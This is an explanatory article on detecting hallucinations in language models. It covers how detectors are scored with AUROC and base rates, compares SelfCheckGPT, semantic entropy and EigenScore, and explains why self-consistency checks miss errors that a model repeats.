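# Detecting hallucinations in language models: prompt-generated training data and the limits of self-consistency checks

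## What a hallucination is and how a detector is scored

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write by repeatedly predicting how a text continues. Their output is nearly always fluent, but some of it is false, and the false parts usually read just like the true ones. Researchers call these false parts hallucinations. A hallucination detector scores how likely an answer is to be a hallucination, so that software can warn the user or pass the answer to a person for checking.

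One family of detectors asks the model the same question several times and treats disagreement among the answers as a sign of error. These detectors miss mistakes that the model repeats every time. Another family trains a small classifier on the numbers the model computes internally as it writes, to tell true answers from false ones. The classifier needs many examples of both, and human labelling is expensive. Prompting a language model to write true and false answers is cheaper, but errors written on request may differ from those a model makes when answering normally.

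### False claims and unsupported claims

A hallucination is a fluent model output that is false, or that the source text given to the model does not support. In their survey *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) call the first a factuality error and the second a faithfulness error. A model that names Jeddah as the capital of Saudi Arabia makes a factuality error, since the capital is Riyadh. A model given a passage about plastic harming marine life makes a faithfulness error if, when asked what harm plastic does, it answers that plastic disrupts recycling in cities, because the passage does not mention recycling.

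An unsupported claim can still be true. In another of the survey's examples, a model correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, a detail absent from the reference text. The date may well be right. If it is, a detector of false statements should let it pass, but one that checks summaries against their sources should still flag it. Conversely, a faithful summary of a mistaken article repeats the article's mistakes.

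Whether a hedged answer counts as a hallucination is less settled. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue that only a confident wrong answer should count. They put "I am not sure, but maybe Jeddah" in a separate category because the reader can see from the hedge that the answer needs checking. They audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and 4 said they had done so in their own work.

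This affects how good a detector looks. When Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 published methods on two language models, the detection methods scored expressed uncertainty higher than confident errors. If a dataset counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer, these methods would therefore get credit for detecting uncertainty that any reader can see.

### Confabulation

A confabulation is a wrong and arbitrary answer that changes when someone asks the same question again. For example, a model asked twice for the birthday of an obscure chemist may give a date in March, then one in July. The model assigns neither date a high probability, and the disagreement between the answers reveals the error.

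Many hallucinations recur each time the model answers. If a myth is common in a model's training text, the model may repeat it on every attempt. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cites TruthfulQA, a question set that tests for familiar human misconceptions, to point out that a wrong answer need not come from random guessing. A model can also misread a supplied passage in the same way each time. Resampling the answer exposes confabulations, but there is no reason to expect it to expose these recurring errors.

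The word "confabulation" comes from medicine, where it describes false accounts that some patients with brain damage give without meaning to deceive. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, treat such parallels with human cognition as explanatory analogies only. Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" in a different technical sense, for a confident error that no rephrasing of the question, change of instruction or change of sampling settings corrects. If at least one of those changes brings out the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion". The two technical senses of confabulation overlap. The chemist's birthday, which changes from answer to answer, fits both if no phrasing ever produces the right date. A myth that the model repeats under every phrasing fits only the definition of Kim and colleagues.

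### How a model produces an answer

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary and converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A program then picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

Picking at random in proportion to the probabilities is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how far sampling strays from the favourites. If token i has raw score z(i) and the temperature is T, its probability is

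p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose only three tokens are in play for the capital of Saudi Arabia, with raw scores of 2 for Riyadh, 1 for Jeddah and 0 for Dammam. The temperature changes the probabilities as follows.

| Temperature | Riyadh | Jeddah | Dammam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

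At temperature 1 this model gives a wrong capital about one time in three, and at 0.5 about one time in eight. How much a model's answers disagree therefore depends partly on the temperature the experimenter chooses, and a wrong answer that looks stable at a low temperature may vary at a higher one.

As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. Greedy decoding can miss the model's most likely answer, although papers often describe its output that way. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it. If the first token has probability 0.6 and its best continuation has probability 0.5, the answer has probability 0.30. A different first token with probability 0.4 and a continuation with probability 0.9 gives 0.36, but greedy decoding never finds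 that answer. The greedy answer is still repeatable in practice, and it is a natural choice when a detector has to judge a single answer per question.

To compute these probabilities, the model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a token's vector using the vectors of the tokens before it. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers each, so it produces about 131,000 numbers for each token of an answer. The model computes its next-token scores from only the last layer's vector.

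### What a detector can see

A detector that has only a chatbot's text, which any user can obtain, can check the claims against an external source (retrieval) or request several answers and compare them. Alansari and Luqman judge that retrieval deals well with factual errors but depends heavily on the quality of the source. Comparing answers needs no external source, but they judge that it has trouble with subtle factual errors and that its results depend on how the answers are sampled.

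Some services also return the probability of each token. These probabilities are a partial guide to whether a model knows the answer, but they often mislead. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes several reasons. The same claim can be worded in many ways. "Riyadh" and "The capital is Riyadh" split the probability of one claim, so each looks less certain than the claim is. Semantic entropy addresses this by measuring how sampled answers spread over groups of equal meaning. Training on human ratings, which makes models more helpful, also skews the token probabilities. And a high probability can reflect a bias toward a particular answer rather than knowledge. The paper notes that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, may answer "7" more than 60% of the time when asked for a random number between 1 and 10.

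They also distinguish confidence, an estimate of whether one specific answer is correct, from uncertainty, the spread of belief over all possible answers. In the example above at temperature 1, the model assigns a probability of 0.67 to Riyadh and 0.24 to Jeddah, but the spread over the three cities is the same whichever one it names. A detector that measures only the spread therefore gives every answer to a question the same score. It can identify risky questions, but it can't separate right from wrong answers to the same question.

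Only people who can run a model themselves have access to its hidden states. That means the developer or, if the weights are downloadable, anyone with suitable hardware. Hidden states contain far more information than the final probabilities, and some of it may bear on whether the answer is true. Researchers look for that information with probes, which are small classifiers trained on hidden states. There is some evidence that hidden states help with errors that no rephrasing corrects, for which Kim and colleagues found internal signals more informative than output-level signals. The model states these errors with no sign of doubt, so a detector can learn little from the text.

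### Question sets and AUROC

To test a detector, researchers put questions with known answers to a model, mark each of its answers as correct or hallucinated, and check whether the detector's scores separate the two groups. The marking is itself a source of error, since a right answer in an unexpected wording can count as wrong. Five question sets recur in this research:

- TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, on subjects such as health and law.
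- TriviaQA consists of general-knowledge questions by trivia enthusiasts.
- SciQ covers school-level science, including physics, chemistry and biology.
- CoQA has conversations about a passage of text, in which later questions depend on earlier ones.
- TyDi QA has questions in 11 languages of very different structure, together with Wikipedia text that may contain the answer.

TriviaQA mostly tests factual recall, while CoQA mostly tests whether a model can correctly answer questions about a given passage, so a detector can do well on one and badly on the other.

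The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen hallucination gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct answer, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose a detector gives three hallucinations scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two correct answers scores of 0.5 and 0.2. The hallucination has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.3 against 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

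The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". In use, a detector flags every answer that scores above a chosen threshold. In the example, a threshold of 0.55 catches two of the three hallucinations and flags no correct answers. Lowering it to 0.25 catches all three but also flags one of the two correct answers. The curve plots the share of hallucinations caught against the share of correct answers flagged, over all possible thresholds, and the area under it equals the fraction of correctly ordered pairs.

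AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged. A high AUROC therefore does not mean that a score of 0.9 corresponds to a 90% chance of error, and it does not determine where to put the threshold.

### Base rates and current hallucination rates

AUROC also doesn't account for how common hallucinations are, which matters a great deal to anyone acting on the flags. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a detector catches 80% of the wrong answers while flagging 10% of the correct ones. It flags 40 wrong answers and 95 correct ones, so only about 30% of its 135 flags are right. If 500 of the 1,000 answers were wrong, the same detector would raise 450 flags and 400 of them (89%) would be right, though its AUROC could be identical in both cases.

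How often current models hallucinate depends on the denominator. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of factual recall across many fields that penalises wrong answers but not refusals. Artificial Analysis, the testing company behind it, publishes results for current models. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model answered about 12% of the questions wrongly.

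The test's official "hallucination rate" is instead the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. Fable 5.2 failed to answer 21% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to about 12%, so its rate is above 50%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, at 4%, and LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has the third-lowest, at 8%. A low rate shows that a model declines when it would otherwise be wrong, but it is weak evidence of how much the model knows.

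Accuracy and this hallucination rate can rise together. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that, on the earlier version of the test, Claude Fable 5.1 had higher accuracy than Fable 5 (67.2% against 65.4%) but also a higher hallucination rate (72.6% against 63.6%). The newer model attempted more questions, and the gains and losses cancelled out in the net score. Many other models also guess. *Jais 3* (2026), a paper on a family of Arabic-centred models, compared three frontier models on a set of short factual questions and found that two of them guessed on almost every question they could not answer correctly. The paper partly blames benchmarks that give credit only for correct answers, because a guess can earn a point that a refusal can't.

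The relevant figure for a detector is the share of wrong answers among the answers a model gives. On 1,000 AA-Omniscience questions, Fable 5.2 would give about 790 correct answers and 120 wrong ones, leaving aside refusals and partial answers. The detector from the example would flag 96 of the wrong answers and 79 of the correct ones, so a little over half of its flags would be right. These are difficult questions, from a set that excludes those most models could answer. Errors are probably rarer on easier everyday questions, in which case most flags would be false alarms.

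## Comparing several answers to the same question

Self-consistency checks are based on the assumption that a model's answers agree when it has learned a fact and vary when it is guessing. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) illustrates this with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model puts most of its probability on "footballer", because Messi probably appears many times in its training text. After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally likely, so each new sample may name a different one.

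The assumption fails for the repeated errors described earlier. It also fails when a model gives different answers that are all correct, so the check wrongly flags them as hallucinations.

### SelfCheckGPT

SelfCheckGPT checks a long answer sentence by sentence and needs only the model's text. The user gets the main answer at temperature 0, then asks the same question N more times at temperature 1. A program compares each sentence of the main answer with each sample and gives a score between 0 (the sample supports the sentence) and 1 (it does not). The sentence's final score is the average over the samples:

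S(i) = (1/N) Σ x(i, n),

where x(i, n) is the score of sentence i against sample n. If 15 of 20 samples fail to support a sentence about where a chemist was born, that sentence scores 0.75.

Manakul and colleagues tried five ways of making the comparison:

- **Prompting:** a language model says whether the sample supports the sentence. Yes counts as 0, no as 1, and anything else as 0.5.
- **Entailment:** a small classifier estimates the probability that the sample contradicts the sentence.
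- **Question answering:** a program writes multiple-choice questions about the sentence, answers them from the main answer and from each sample, and counts the mismatches.
- **BERTScore:** a program finds the most similar sentence in each sample, using word vectors, and gives a high score if even the best match is poor.
- **Word counts:** a program pools all the samples and looks for words in the sentence that rarely occur in them.

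The word-count variant takes the least compute. *SelfCheck-Eval*, a recent method based on it, also counts words with very similar meanings, so that a synonym isn't mistaken for a new claim.

In the original test, a then state-of-the-art version of GPT-3 wrote Wikipedia-style passages on 238 subjects, mostly people. The team labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand and found only 27% accurate. They scored each detector by the area under the precision-recall curve, which tracks what share of the flagged sentences are wrong as the detector catches more of the wrong ones. Guessing scores 0.73, the share of sentences with errors. Prompting and entailment both scored 0.93, and the best score from GPT-3's own token probabilities was 0.88.

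Those figures look impressive partly because most of the sentences were false. On the harder task of finding completely wrong sentences in passages that GPT-3 had not invented outright, guessing scored 0.30 and prompting 0.53. When the team replaced the samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, the correlation between the prompting method's passage scores and the human ratings rose from 0.78 to 0.86, so a model's other answers were a decent but incomplete substitute for a source.

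### Semantic entropy

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced semantic entropy in *Semantic Uncertainty*. The method samples several answers to the question and groups them by meaning, putting two answers in the same group if each entails the other. The comparison includes the question, because "Paris" entails "The capital of France is Paris" only as a reply to a question about France's capital. A program compares each answer in turn with one member of every existing group and opens a new group if none matches. Kuhn and colleagues used a small classifier to judge entailment. Checked against 300 hand-labelled cases, it was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA.

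The last step computes the entropy over the groups:

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c),

where p(c) is the share of the answers in group c. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Suppose a model answers ten times that the capital of Saudi Arabia is some city, and seven answers mean Riyadh, two Jeddah and one Dammam. Then

SE = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats.

The entropy is 0 if all ten answers agree and ln 10, or about 2.30, if they all differ. Without grouping, the entropy would be computed over exact wordings. If the seven Riyadh answers were all worded differently, it would then be 2.16, close to the maximum, even though the model mostly gives the same city.

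Semantic entropy is 0.80 here whether the answer being checked is Riyadh or Jeddah, whereas SelfCheckGPT scores each answer separately. With the same ten samples, its prompting variant would ideally give Riyadh 0.3, because three samples don't support it, and Jeddah 0.8, because eight don't.

Each group's share can be calculated from simple counts, as above, or from the token probabilities of the sampled answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) found in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that the two versions perform similarly, so the method can be used with services that return only text. The benchmark *OpenHalDet* (2026) uses probabilities when they are available and equal weights otherwise.

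The three-city model from the previous section has an exact entropy of 0.83 nats at temperature 1 and 0.44 at temperature 0.5, so a threshold chosen at one temperature would not suit the other. Kuhn and colleagues got their best results on TriviaQA at 0.5, because higher temperatures made the answers more varied but less accurate. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) points out that models trained to follow instructions may vary their answers little even when they are uncertain. Their entropy can then be misleadingly low at any temperature.

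### How well semantic entropy detects errors

Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on OPT, an open model from Meta, with ten answers per question. On TriviaQA, the largest version's answers had an average of 3.9 distinct meanings for questions it got wrong and 1.9 for those it got right. On CoQA, where the model can read the relevant passage, the averages were 1.8 and 1.3. Counting the distinct meanings gave an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA and 0.66 on CoQA, while semantic entropy gave 0.83 and 0.77.

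Farquhar and colleagues ran a broader test, published in *Nature*. They used six open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on five question sets:

- TriviaQA,
- SQuAD, with questions about Wikipedia passages,
- NQ-Open, with real Google searches,
- BioASQ, on the life sciences,
- SVAMP, with elementary maths problems.

For each of the 30 combinations, the model gave ten sentence-length answers to each of 400 test questions at temperature 1. It also answered each question once at temperature 0.1, and this answer was treated as its best attempt. GPT-4 judged whether the best attempt matched the reference answer, and GPT-3.5 grouped the ten answers.

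Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 and ranged from 0.78 to 0.81 across model families and sizes. Entropy without grouping answers by meaning scored 0.691. A method that shows the model its own sampled answers and asks whether the main one is true scored 0.698, and a probe trained on labelled answers scored 0.687.

The paper explicitly targets confabulations and excludes errors learned from false training text, lies told in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, which tests for misconceptions that models tend to repeat with confidence.

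Farquhar and colleagues also argue that confabulations must be a large part of real errors, because semantic entropy beat the probe, which can in principle catch other kinds of error too. This argument seems weaker than their main result. The probe was a simple classifier trained on 400 questions per dataset, and a better one might have beaten semantic entropy. The team also withheld the passages that accompany some of the questions, because the models made too few mistakes with them. That probably raised the share of errors caused by missing knowledge, which resampling exposes best.

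Longer texts need extra steps, because two biographies of the same person can differ just by covering different facts. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and split them into 150 factual claims, 45 of them false. For each claim, a model wrote six questions that the claim might answer. GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the claim's score was the average entropy over its questions. This method worked better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true, with or without first showing it the sampled answers. Most of the method's mistakes came from questions that didn't address the main point of the claim.

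Very small models may behave differently. In *HalluScan*, Cherif (2026) tested models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters with five samples per question and found that semantic entropy was higher for correct answers, the reverse of the expected pattern. A simpler check, which measured the overlap between the claims in each pair of samples, had an AUROC of 0.638. The whole test covered 600 responses, so it gives reason for caution with small models but not a precise estimate.

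### EigenScore

EigenScore measures disagreement in the model's hidden states, without a separate step to group the answers. In *INSIDE*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) sample ten answers and represent each as a vector, the hidden state of its last token at a middle layer. A 10 × 10 covariance matrix records how closely each pair of vectors is related, and its eigenvalues measure how much the vectors extend along separate directions. When the answers are the same, one eigenvalue is large and the rest are close to zero, while varied answers produce several sizeable eigenvalues.

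The score is the average logarithm of the eigenvalues,

E = (1/K) Σ log λ(i),

where K is the number of answers. The method first adds 0.001 to each eigenvalue, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. In one of the paper's examples, LLaMA-7B always named the Detroit Red Wings when asked who had won the most Stanley Cups. The eigenvalues were 5.24 and nine times 0.001, which gives (0.72 − 27)/10 = −2.63 with base-10 logarithms. When the model attributed a quotation to Douglas MacArthur, Elvis Presley, Robin Williams and others, the score was −1.61. The threshold was −1.74, so EigenScore correctly flagged the misattributed quotation but passed the hockey answer, which should have been the Montreal Canadiens.

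Chen and colleagues tried to reduce such misses by clipping extreme values in the hidden states during generation, which raised AUROC by at most 1.8 points. With clipping, EigenScore reached an AUROC of 0.80 on CoQA for LLaMA-7B, compared with 0.75 for a measure of word overlap between the samples. On TriviaQA, where most answers are one or two words long, EigenScore had no advantage over average token probability (0.83 against 0.84).

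EigenScore also beat semantic entropy in a separate comparison on CoQA, although the semantic-entropy figures came from another paper. When Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran both methods themselves in *Decoding Memories*, semantic entropy beat EigenScore. The AUROC scores for Llama 2 7B Chat were as follows.

| Detector | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | SQuAD | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.864 | 0.818 | 0.825 | 0.779 |
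| EigenScore | 0.706 | 0.658 | 0.700 | 0.663 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.649 | 0.649 | 0.705 | 0.612 |

Semantic entropy also scored highest on all four question sets with a second model, Mistral 7B. The two papers used different models, question sets and methods of grading answers, and the grading method alone can change the scores considerably. The later comparison is still the better guide to how these methods rank on chat models, because one team tested them all under the same conditions.

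### The cost of sampling

Gao and colleagues estimate that self-consistency checks take 5 to 10 times as much computation as a single answer. Long texts take more. In the biography test, each claim needed 18 new answers, or about 130 per biography. SelfCheckGPT's original test drew 20 samples for each passage of about eight sentences, so its prompting variant needed about 160 comparisons per passage. Grouping short answers with a small classifier takes much less computation than generating them, and EigenScore's own calculation takes a small fraction of a second.

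Drawing fewer samples takes less compute, but the check then misses more errors. If a model gives the same wrong answer 70% of the time, five samples will all repeat it about 17% of the time, and ten samples about 3%. Chen and colleagues found that detection improved up to about 15 samples and then levelled off. In *HEDGE* (2025), a study of models that answer questions about images, scores stabilised at about 10 to 15 samples. Cutting SelfCheckGPT's samples from 20 to 4, however, lowered its correlation with human ratings only from 0.78 to 0.76.

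Small samples also understate how widely a model is guessing. A model that spreads its guesses evenly over 50 dates has an entropy of 3.91 nats, but the entropy calculated directly from ten samples can't exceed 2.30. *Mind the Unseen Mass* (2026) corrects for this by estimating how many meanings the samples missed, partly from how many meanings appear only once. The correction helps most when there are the fewest samples.

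Gao and colleagues speed up the sampling. Answers to the same question often start with the same words, such as "The capital of Brazil is", so their program stores the computations for those words and reuses them. It also chooses unimportant words less randomly so that it can reuse more. This made generation 1.9 to 2.8 times faster, so ten answers take about as long as four or five did before. Average AUROC fell by no more than half a point on any dataset, though individual detectors changed more, and SelfCheckGPT lost five points in one case.

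Other methods need only one answer. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) describes one that computes the entropy of the next-token probabilities at every step of an answer. It then compares the average and maximum of these entropies with token entropies collected from correct answers. For example, if the average exceeds 80% of the reference values and the maximum exceeds 98%, the score is √(0.80 × 0.98), or about 0.89. Across eight question sets and ten models, the paper found no statistically significant difference between this score and methods that sample several answers. This doesn't show that the methods are equally good, but it is a strong result for a method that needs so little computation. The method requires access to token probabilities.

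In *A Statistical Measure of Trust in Generative AI*, Ermilova, Yakupova and colleagues (2026) also work from a single answer. They train a classifier on 15 indicators drawn from token probabilities and hidden states, after calibrating some of them against a larger model. Their new indicators helped most on medical questions and short programs, and gave mixed results in maths. A probe can also learn to predict semantic entropy from the hidden states of one answer. Cherif instead chooses for each input between detectors that need more or less computation, which cut computation by a factor of about 1.7.

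### False alarms

Some questions have many right answers. A model asked ten times to name a city in Saudi Arabia may give ten different cities, all correct. The semantic entropy is then 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten samples and far above the 0.80 of the model that was unsure about the capital. Self-consistency checks therefore work best on questions with a single short answer, and much less well on requests for examples, suggestions or opinions.

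Ambiguous questions cause the same problem, but it is harder to notice. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) gives the example of a question about a number of levels, where both 256 (all levels) and 21 (levels before the difficulty stops rising) are valid answers. A predictor based on semantic entropy put the chance of error at 73.8%. On ambiguous question sets, a simple score based on the model's highest probability often did better than semantic entropy. Ermilova and colleagues point out that the spread of answers partly reflects how ambiguous the prompt is, regardless of the quality of any particular answer. A separate classifier for ambiguous questions can help, and when it flags one, software could ask the user what they meant.

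Mistakes in grouping produce false alarms even when the question is clear. Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that correctly dated the launch of BSkyB's digital service to 1998 in some samples and to 1 October 1998 in others. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the two-way test put them in separate groups and the method wrongly predicted a confabulation. If ten answers all mean the same thing, the program makes nine comparisons, and even if each had only an independent 5% chance of failing, at least one answer would end up in the wrong group 37% of the time. One misplaced answer raises the entropy from 0 to 0.33 nats, the same as if the model had named a different city in one of the ten answers.

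Comparing answers as vectors avoids the strict logical test of entailment. LLaMA-7B alternated between "Britain", "England" and "Great Britain" when asked from whom the United States won its independence. Four other measures flagged this as a hallucination, but EigenScore, which compares vectors, did not. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) groups answers whose sentence vectors, taken from a multilingual encoder, have a cosine similarity above 0.75. In *HEDGE*, grouping by vectors kept improving up to 10 to 15 samples, while grouping by entailment levelled off earlier and was more sensitive to differences in wording.

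However, looser grouping can hide disagreement. For the biographies, Farquhar and colleagues grouped two answers if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. Under that rule, "1998" matches both "1 October 1998" and "3 March 1998", although the two dates contradict each other. If "1998" is the first member of a group and the program compares each new answer only with the first member, all three answers go into one group and the entropy is 0.

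## Wrong answers that a model repeats

*SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) argues that agreement among a model's answers is neither sufficient nor necessary for truth. Asked whether pi is smaller than 3.2, ChatGPT repeatedly gave the wrong answer. Asked whether a certain US state had ever had a senator who attended a certain college, it answered correctly at temperature 0 but gave several wrong answers at a higher temperature. A self-consistency check would pass the false answer about pi and flag the true one about the senator.

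A self-consistency check that flags a true answer wastes a little of someone's time, but one that passes a repeated error makes that error look more trustworthy.

A model can repeat a wrong answer while changing its explanation. In another of their examples, a model answered that 3691 is not prime because it is divisible by 7 and 13, and in a later sample gave the divisors as 7 and 19. None of these numbers divides 3691, which is prime. A program that compares only the answers, not the explanations, would find no inconsistency between the two samples.

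### How common repeated errors are

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call such mistakes self-consistent errors. To identify them, they have Llama 3.1 70B compare the model's greedy answer with the reference answer. If the greedy answer is wrong, they sample 15 more answers at temperature 0.5. The error is self-consistent if all 15 have the same meaning as the greedy answer under the two-way entailment test that semantic entropy uses, and inconsistent if any of them differs in meaning.

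Nine models were tested on TriviaQA and SciQ, five from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series (3 to 72 billion parameters) and four from Meta's Llama series (1 to 70 billion). Larger models made far fewer varying errors than smaller ones, but about as many repeated errors or slightly more.

Repeated errors therefore make up a larger share of a model's errors as the model grows. Suppose a small model makes 300 varying and 100 repeated errors on 1,000 questions, and a large one makes 100 of each. The large model is right more often, but resampling misses half of its errors, compared with a quarter of the small model's.

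The count depends on the sampling temperature. Suppose a model gives a one-word wrong answer with probability 0.9 and one other answer with probability 0.1 at temperature 1. All 15 samples then repeat the error 21% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the probability of the wrong answer rises to almost 0.99, and all 15 samples repeat it 83% of the time. If larger models concentrate more probability on their first choice, some of the trend could come from the low temperature. The trend may also look different in current models, because the ones tested date from 2024 and none was built to reason at length before answering.

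*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found something similar in medicine, though it defined consistency as how uniformly a model applies a concept across related prompts. Among models that scored equally on a benchmark of medical knowledge, the more consistent ones were more prone to a set of known medical mistakes. But within any one model, consistency on a concept did not predict where the model would go wrong. The result may therefore help in choosing between models, but not in flagging individual answers.

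### How detectors perform on repeated errors

Tan and colleagues then tested four kinds of detector on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, and a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model. For each question set, they built one test in which every error was repeated and another in which every error varied. Both tests had the same number of errors and correct answers, so a probe had the same amount of training data in each.

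The first detector averages the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. The second shows the model its own answer and measures the probability the model gives to "true". The third computes semantic entropy from ten samples at temperature 0.5, and the fourth applies a probe to the hidden state of the answer's last token. The AUROC scores for Llama 3.1 8B were as follows.

| Detector | SciQ, varying errors | SciQ, repeated errors | TriviaQA, varying errors | TriviaQA, repeated errors |
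|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Probability of "true" | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.79 |

Every detector did worse on repeated errors, and semantic entropy's score dropped the most. Across the four models, it scored between 0.36 and 0.54 on these errors, which is no better than guessing and sometimes clearly worse.

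Probe scores fell less on repeated errors. A probe trained on the same question set scored between 0.75 and 0.86 on them, on average about 0.10 lower than on varying errors. For a probe trained on the other question set, the average drop was 0.14. Tan and colleagues conclude that the model's hidden states may not contain enough information to detect repeated errors. That seems right, but 0.79 is still a useful score and far above anything resampling achieved.

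Models may state more confidence in their wrong answers than in their right ones. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) asked four families of open models how confident they were and found that stated confidence was inversely related to accuracy, with an AUROC of 0.28 to 0.36. Confidence was highest when the models elaborated on plausible inventions, such as a syndrome with a made-up name.

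### Why semantic entropy scores below 0.5

The low scores of semantic entropy follow largely from the definition of a repeated error. Samples that all agree have an entropy of 0, the lowest possible score. Suppose every error in a test has zero entropy, and so does a share p of the correct answers. AUROC compares each error with each correct answer:

- With probability p, the correct answer also has zero entropy. The two tie, which counts as half.
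- With probability 1 − p, the correct answer has a higher entropy than the error. The detector ranks the pair the wrong way round, which counts as 0.

The result is

AUROC = p × ½ + (1 − p) × 0 = p/2.

It can't exceed 0.5, and reaches 0.5 only if the model never varies a correct answer. The formula gives the 0.46 for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ if 92% of the correct answers had zero entropy.

The formula is only approximate for real data, and two of the eight scores were slightly above 0.5. One possible reason is that ten new samples can vary even if the earlier 15 didn't. If a model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, there is a 46% chance that all 15 samples will repeat it, and then a 40% chance that at least one of the next ten will differ.

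The team selected the repeated errors for their lack of disagreement, so semantic entropy was bound to fail on them. The selection also makes semantic entropy look better on the varying errors, because it removes the cases the method can't detect. The more informative findings are how many repeated errors there are and how well the other detectors do on them, since the team didn't use those detectors' scores to sort the errors.

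In an ordinary test, the two kinds of error are mixed together. AUROC is an average over errors, so if 30% of them are repeated, the expected score for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ is

0.3 × 0.46 + 0.7 × 0.88 ≈ 0.75.

The detector's score of 0.75 averages over two kinds of error. It is good at finding the 70% of errors that vary between samples, but no better than chance at finding the 30% that the model repeats. Even a check that perfectly separated every varying error from the correct answers could score at most 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85.

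Agreement is still evidence that an answer is right. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong and, when resampled, consistently repeats 30 of the wrong answers and 828 (92%) of the 900 correct ones. Of these 858 stable answers, 96.5% are correct, compared with 90% of all answers, but the user can't find the 30 errors among them by sampling again.

Recent evidence suggests that signals from a single answer detect errors less well than comparisons of several answers. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) audited an Apple model that runs on the user's device. The model's stated confidence averaged about 99%, and a classifier that used only what a user can see of an answer was barely better than guessing at detecting confident errors (AUROC 0.55). A SelfCheckGPT-style comparison of five samples beat the best single-answer signal by 0.19 on factual questions and 0.11 on maths problems.

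### Confident errors on questions a model can answer

A model that has learned a falsehood will naturally repeat it. More surprisingly, models also give wrong answers with high certainty to questions they can answer correctly. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for such cases in three steps:

1. They asked a question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times at temperature 0.5, and kept it only if all six answers were right.
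2. They asked it again after a short introduction, for example a child's request for help with a school project, and looked for wrong greedy answers.
3. They measured the certainty of each wrong answer by the probability of its first token, by that token's lead over the next most likely one, and by semantic entropy.

They then set the threshold on each measure that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers fell on the certain side of the threshold.

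Any imperfect threshold leaves some errors on the wrong side, so high-certainty errors might be ordinary errors with a noisy score. To test this, the team checked whether the same questions produced high-certainty errors after two different introductions. For a Mistral model on TriviaQA, with certainty measured by token probability, the overlap was 28%, compared with 5% for random samples of the same size drawn from the model's errors. This is good evidence that high-certainty errors are tied to particular questions, though most of them still depended on the introduction.

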